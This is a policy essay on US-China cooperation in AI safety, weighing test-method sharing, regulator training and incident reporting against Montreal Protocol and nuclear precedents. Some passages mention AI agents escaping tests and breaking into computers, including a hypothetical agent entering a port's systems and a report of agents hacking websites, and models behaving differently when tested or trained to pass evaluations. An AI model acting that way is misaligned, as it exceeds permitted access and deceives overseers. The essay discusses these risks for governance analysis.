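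Some safety knowledge gives its owner little advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares it to aviation safety information, which Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. The paper lists risk evaluations as a promising subject for cooperation, while Bucknall and colleagues consider them a harder area for it. These views are compatible if rivals begin with evaluations that don't require sharing secrets.

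Complexity also affects how easily safety technology can be shared. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and deep trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. The United States could explain early nuclear locks to the Soviet Union in the 1960s because the locks were simple. A written test method is likewise easier to share than a security device inside a chip.

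*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and recommends inviting Chinese experts into existing international forums first. Some Chinese and American researchers already collaborate on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

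Better tests could also fill gaps in Chinese developers' practices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that these developers acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. Shanghai AI Laboratory's methods were closer to American and British ones.

### Regulator training and incident warnings

Training helps officials question a seller's safety claims and can also benefit the country that provides it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, argues that sharing methods with partner institutes would spare companies conflicting demands and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

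The number of courses is a poor measure of their value. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index with graded criteria, credits governments for training programmes abroad that include governance, safety or ethics. Under that wording, a programme could qualify with one afternoon on ethics and no instruction in testing.

The index has stricter criteria for emergencies. To get the top grade, a country needs cross-border arrangements for sharing information, joint outputs such as notices, and practical exercises. An incident channel that two governments had set up but never rehearsed would on its own earn only a B, the middle of five grades.

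A warning can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it can also reveal a flaw to a hostile intelligence service before engineers have fixed it, so the sender has to decide how much to include. Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an AI incident and rules on how serious a case must be to be reported and who should receive which information. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss cases that companies keep private.

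China Daily reported that Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments also tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what unreleased models can do. This would help each side judge whether the other was approaching something catastrophic. But the data centre locations would also give military planners a list of targets, so this is a poor place to start.

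### Access in return for safety standards

China's diplomats have asked for technology access as part of cooperation on AI. Some Western researchers propose instead that leading countries offer access to those that accept safety standards. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Clare, Manning and Dennis list this among the motives for benefit sharing, their term for efforts to spread AI's gains across countries.

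Clare and colleagues distinguish three things a country could share. Development resources such as computing power, data and training do the most for a recipient's independence but can spread dangerous abilities. Access to finished systems is easier to arrange but needs protection against misuse. Money leaves recipients the most freedom but may not give them any part in developing the technology. They also caution that aid may create dependence, that companies and governments may refuse to give up valuable assets, and that markets may spread many of the benefits anyway. Open models have already been downloaded hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries.

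*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a stricter arrangement in which states would have to be certified and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines the redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and measures to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. China's offers to developing countries cover much of the technology transfer and capacity building, with few published safety conditions.

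Free Chinese models limit what Washington could achieve by attaching its own safety conditions to technology access, because a government that dislikes those conditions can download one instead. Conditional access would work better if the United States and China, the two main suppliers, agreed on a minimum standard, which gives them another reason to compare test methods.

### A package without chips

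Suppose the United States and China tried to trade only the less dangerous kinds of access. The terms below are invented, but the first resembles the exchange of testing methods that Bessent, in November 2026, said he expected.

- The United States gives China methods for testing whether a model might escape human control, or behave differently when it recognises a test. It withholds tests for hacking and biological weapons.
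- American specialists train Chinese regulators to use these methods, and the course is also open to officials from developing countries.
- China tells the United States within 24 hours when a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into computers there. The United States does the same for American agents in China.

At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on both test subjects, China Daily reported. He thought the exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side.

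Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes a test and enters the computers of an American port. The company informs its regulator, whose newly trained staff work out what the agent did. China gives the US government the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the affected computers and instructions for stopping the agent, but not the model's design or a list of the chips used to train it. The port can then repair its systems, and American officers have some evidence that China is not preparing an attack.

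The United States gets early warnings and better-tested Chinese models, which matters because people worldwide download them. China gets the test methods and warnings about American agents. Those warnings are useful because, as The Straits Times reported, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Developing countries get officials who can test the AI they import.

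Sharing test methods would show China what American testers look for, and a developer could train a model to pass without making it safer. Washington could reduce this problem by sharing the general method but keeping its test questions secret. An incident report from a Chinese company would reveal what the company's agent can do, and perhaps that it was running on foreign chips rented without the necessary American licence. To keep companies from hiding such cases, Washington might have to promise not to use the reports to enforce export controls.

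US officials would also want to know whether China was reporting every case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many ideal technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often take their place. This package could begin without inspections because an intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers, so investigators could find some unreported cases later. They might still struggle to prove whose agent was responsible. The package leaves out accidents that stay inside a Chinese laboratory because they would be much harder to detect.

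Beijing might refuse the package because it does nothing for hardware self-reliance or regime stability, which KPBS describes as central Chinese concerns. Chinese officials might also see the exchange as espionage. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks let Americans see China's successes and failures, and spoke of understanding its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's best laboratories may already know much of what the Americans would teach, so Beijing might think it would learn too little to justify the exposure.

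Washington might refuse to cooperate on AI safety, partly because a more controllable model is also more useful to an army. Officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models would have to explain to Congress why they were teaching China how to test its models. They might also doubt that China would report an embarrassing accident, and American companies might object to reporting their own accidents.

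The two governments could limit their losses by moving in stages. The United States might first share one test method and hold one training course. Both sides would then rehearse an incident report using an invented case. The United States would share the next method only after China had reported a real incident, or after a year in which American investigators had found no unreported ones. If China stopped reporting, the United States could cancel the next course but could not take back the method it had shared. Even then, Chinese developers might use that method to find a fault before releasing a model.

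## Earlier agreements that traded access for restraint, and talks that linkage stopped

Governments have exchanged money and technology for restraint before. The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China stayed out until richer countries agreed to help pay for the change. The exchange in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was riskier, and its results have been more mixed. In 2022 and 2024, by contrast, China stopped talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan that the talks could not settle.

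### Paying for the ozone layer

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. The 1987 Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years, but offered them only loose promises of help. China and India refused to join. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that they used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals but had more than a third of the world's people. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories. Projected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had followed the treaty's rules.

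China stood to gain from the treaty. An official at its environment agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that the country would keep making ozone-depleting chemicals because it had to modernise. In 1989 China proposed a fund financed entirely by industrialised countries and asked for free substitutes for the chemicals. As in the earlier numerical example, a government that would gain from an agreement could gain more by refusing to join until it was offered better terms.

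The members agreed to most of these demands in London in June 1990. They set up a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States would contribute a quarter. Some donors tied their payments to whether the holdouts joined. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

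The fund's terms did not name China or India, but the fund grew after China joined. China's delegate said in London that he would recommend ratification, and his government formally joined on 14 June 1991. Within a week the members raised the fund to $200 million for that reason, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). The increase released $40 million, half of the reserve. The other half was presumably meant for India, which joined in 1992.

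The fund pays what UNEP's *Decision II/8* calls "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use a different coolant, the fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory's ordinary expansion. This rule limited the total cost and tied each payment to a cut in the chemicals the treaty controls.

The promise on technology was weaker. Members agreed to take "every practicable step" to transfer safe substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned many of the patents. A delegate from a developing country complained that rich countries wrote laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe substitutes. China's diplomats could make a similar complaint about AI today.

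Developing countries won a remedy in the amended treaty, which recognised that their ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If a country could not comply because the help fell short, it could notify the other members, who then could not use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against it until they had met to consider the case. Governments had written a form of linkage into the treaty, and the treaty survived with it in place.

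Trade restrictions gave China another reason to join. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993, and they planned to extend the import ban to products containing the chemicals. China sold refrigerators abroad, so it would have lost customers by staying out. Pfluger attributes China's decision to the combination of aid and the threat of lost trade, which came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. China's scientists had also pressed for ozone protection, and its weak environment agency gained staff, training and authority by managing the fund's projects.

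Countries have since phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The atmosphere recovers more slowly because CFCs last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole. Rich countries made most of the early cuts, so China's accession explains only part of the decline, but growth in China could have cancelled much of their effort.

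Countries kept bargaining after they joined. The budget rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996, according to the Multilateral Fund, but recipients still complained. Sharma (1995) reported in *The phase continues* that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out it had expected to cost the fund $2 billion. The fund continues, and in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, slightly more than half of it new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

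### Nuclear technology in return for inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required most of its members to give up nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. China joined in 1992 as one of the five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

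Unlike a CFC substitute, which does not help anyone make CFCs, a nuclear reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb as well as electricity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Plant operators record the uranium and plutonium that enter and leave, and inspectors check these records by weighing and sampling the material. They also seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, the agency's benchmark for a first bomb.

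These checks made the exchange workable because a supplier could sell a reactor without relying only on the buyer's promise. The treaty also forbids members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material.

India had already obtained a research reactor under looser terms. Canada supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both peacefully but did not have to accept international inspections of the reactor. On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

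India had never joined the treaty, so its test is evidence against technology sales that rely on promises, not against the treaty's own exchange. It also shows that a supplier can take back little of what it has provided. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor, the plutonium and its trained engineers. A country that buys AI chips outright would similarly keep them if the supplier ended cooperation.

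Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their export controls. Many developing countries objected that these controls broke the promise in Article IV, much as China now objects to American chip controls. China joined the group in 2004, so it has accepted that suppliers may restrict a technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction after India agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, so countries that had given up weapons in exchange for access could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

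Inspections failed in other ways too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors checked the sites it had declared. Governments later agreed on stronger inspection powers, but each country had to accept them separately. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never tried to build a bomb. It is hard to say how many held back because of Article IV, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, since some never wanted nuclear weapons and others relied on American protection. The treaty is therefore better evidence that access and restraint can coexist under inspection than that access causes restraint.

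### Talks that China stopped over Taiwan

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan. Three days later China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and illegal drugs. In July 2024 it also suspended nuclear arms control talks.

| Subject | Stopped | Resumed | What accompanied the resumption |
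|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | November 2022 | A meeting between Biden and Xi in Bali |
| Military contacts | August 2022 | Agreement in November 2023, first talks in December | The Woodside summit |
| Illegal drugs | August 2022 | November 2023 | The Woodside summit and removal of a Chinese police institute from the US Entity List |
| Nuclear arms control | July 2024 | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 | Not applicable |

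China did not say what would end the 2022 suspensions, and Washington could not undo Pelosi's visit. The climate talks resumed after about three months and the military contacts after about fifteen, although the United States had not changed the Taiwan policy that China had protested. Both presidents by then wanted a calmer relationship, and unofficial dialogues had prepared the return of the military contacts, as KPBS reported.

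A separate dispute prolonged the military break. General Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in March 2023, was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons. China cited the sanctions when it refused a formal meeting with US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin that June. The United States did not lift them, and the obstacle was removed only when China dismissed Li in October for its own reasons.

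During the break, in February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart shortly afterwards, and China declined the call. If Beijing treated the new AI incident channel the same way, the channel could be unavailable when an accident made it necessary.

The drug talks are the closest precedent for trading relief from export controls for cooperation on a shared danger. In 2020 Washington put the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List over alleged abuses in Xinjiang. China argued that the listing obstructed cooperation on drugs. The Commerce Department removed the institute the day after the Woodside summit, where Xi agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The relief was narrow and closely related to the work Washington wanted from China. The dispute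 returned in 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs on China over fentanyl.

China suspended arms control talks with the United States after one round, held in November 2023, and turned down an American offer of another, according to Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. The Foreign Ministry said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", as DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported. China remained willing to communicate if Washington respected its core interests, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). Those interests include Taiwan, so American negotiators could not easily meet the condition.

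Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and secrecy helps protect them, so it had little to gain from discussing how many it has. Beijing still joined the Lima statement that November, so it may be readiest to suspend the talks it values least. If so, a suspension is partly a sign that it expected little from them.

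### Which conditions AI meets

The ozone treaty's 1990 schedule required industrialised countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of the 1986 level by 1995, to 15 percent by 1997 and to zero by 2000. Nuclear inspectors also check a measurable quantity, kilograms of nuclear material. The talks that China suspended imposed no comparable numerical commitment, so China could stop them without breaking one.

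There is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. The computing power used to train it is the nearest candidate, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit more dangerous models each year. A duty to report certain incidents within 24 hours would be easier to assess, though it would restrain less.

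Washington can license chips by number, so it could grant access in return for AI cooperation in steps as small as the ozone fund's payments. The fund's rule on incremental costs might also suit developing countries. For instance, the UN Secretary-General's proposed AI fund could cover a health ministry's extra cost of testing an imported model, while the ministry pays for the model.

In 1990 China was a poor country asking for help with factory conversions, but today other countries would expect it to contribute to an AI fund. Its AI developers lack advanced chips, which money from a fund could not buy without American permission.

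Verification under the ozone treaty began badly. By mid-1991 only 31 of 71 members had supplied complete figures for 1986, the year on which the cuts were based. But scientists could also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then acted against illegal production. The method has limits. UNEP reports that in 2025 members asked for more analysis of a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas, and estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

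Training a dangerous model leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Nuclear accounting does not transfer well either, because it relies on noticing that material is missing, and someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. Governments can count chips and find large data centres, as they can find reactors, but a data centre looks much the same whatever its customers are training.

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that advanced chips are not a safer substitute for the technology an agreement would restrain. The ozone fund paid for chemicals and equipment that did the same job without destroying ozone, so each successful project reduced the danger. A nuclear reactor is closer to the weapon that the treaty restrains, which is why suppliers needed inspectors. Advanced chips are closer still to the danger, because developers use them to train the models that an agreement would restrain.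 Sending China Nvidia's best chips in return for a promise to limit dangerous AI could therefore help it build the systems it had promised to limit.

Test methods and training for regulators are the kinds of AI access most like the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but China may want them less than chips. Chinese-made chips reduce China's dependence on American ones but don't make AI safer. In 1990, Pfluger writes, India similarly feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

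The linked issue in the ozone talks was who would pay, and governments could settle it by agreeing on a sum. The dispute over Taiwan allows no similar compromise. Export controls fall between these two cases because Washington can ease them one item at a time, but a Chinese demand to end every control would be almost as hard to meet as a demand about Taiwan.

Pfluger doubts that other agreements can copy the ozone treaty unless they combine clear, affordable payments with a credible threat of economic loss. In 1990 the treaty's members accounted for more than 90 percent of the production and use of the chemicals it controlled, so a country that stayed out risked losing most of its market. A comparable threat is largely missing for AI. The United States already denies China its best chips, so it cannot use that as a new threat. China also has its own strong models and dozens of partners in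 WAICO, so Washington would struggle to shut it out of the world market for AI.
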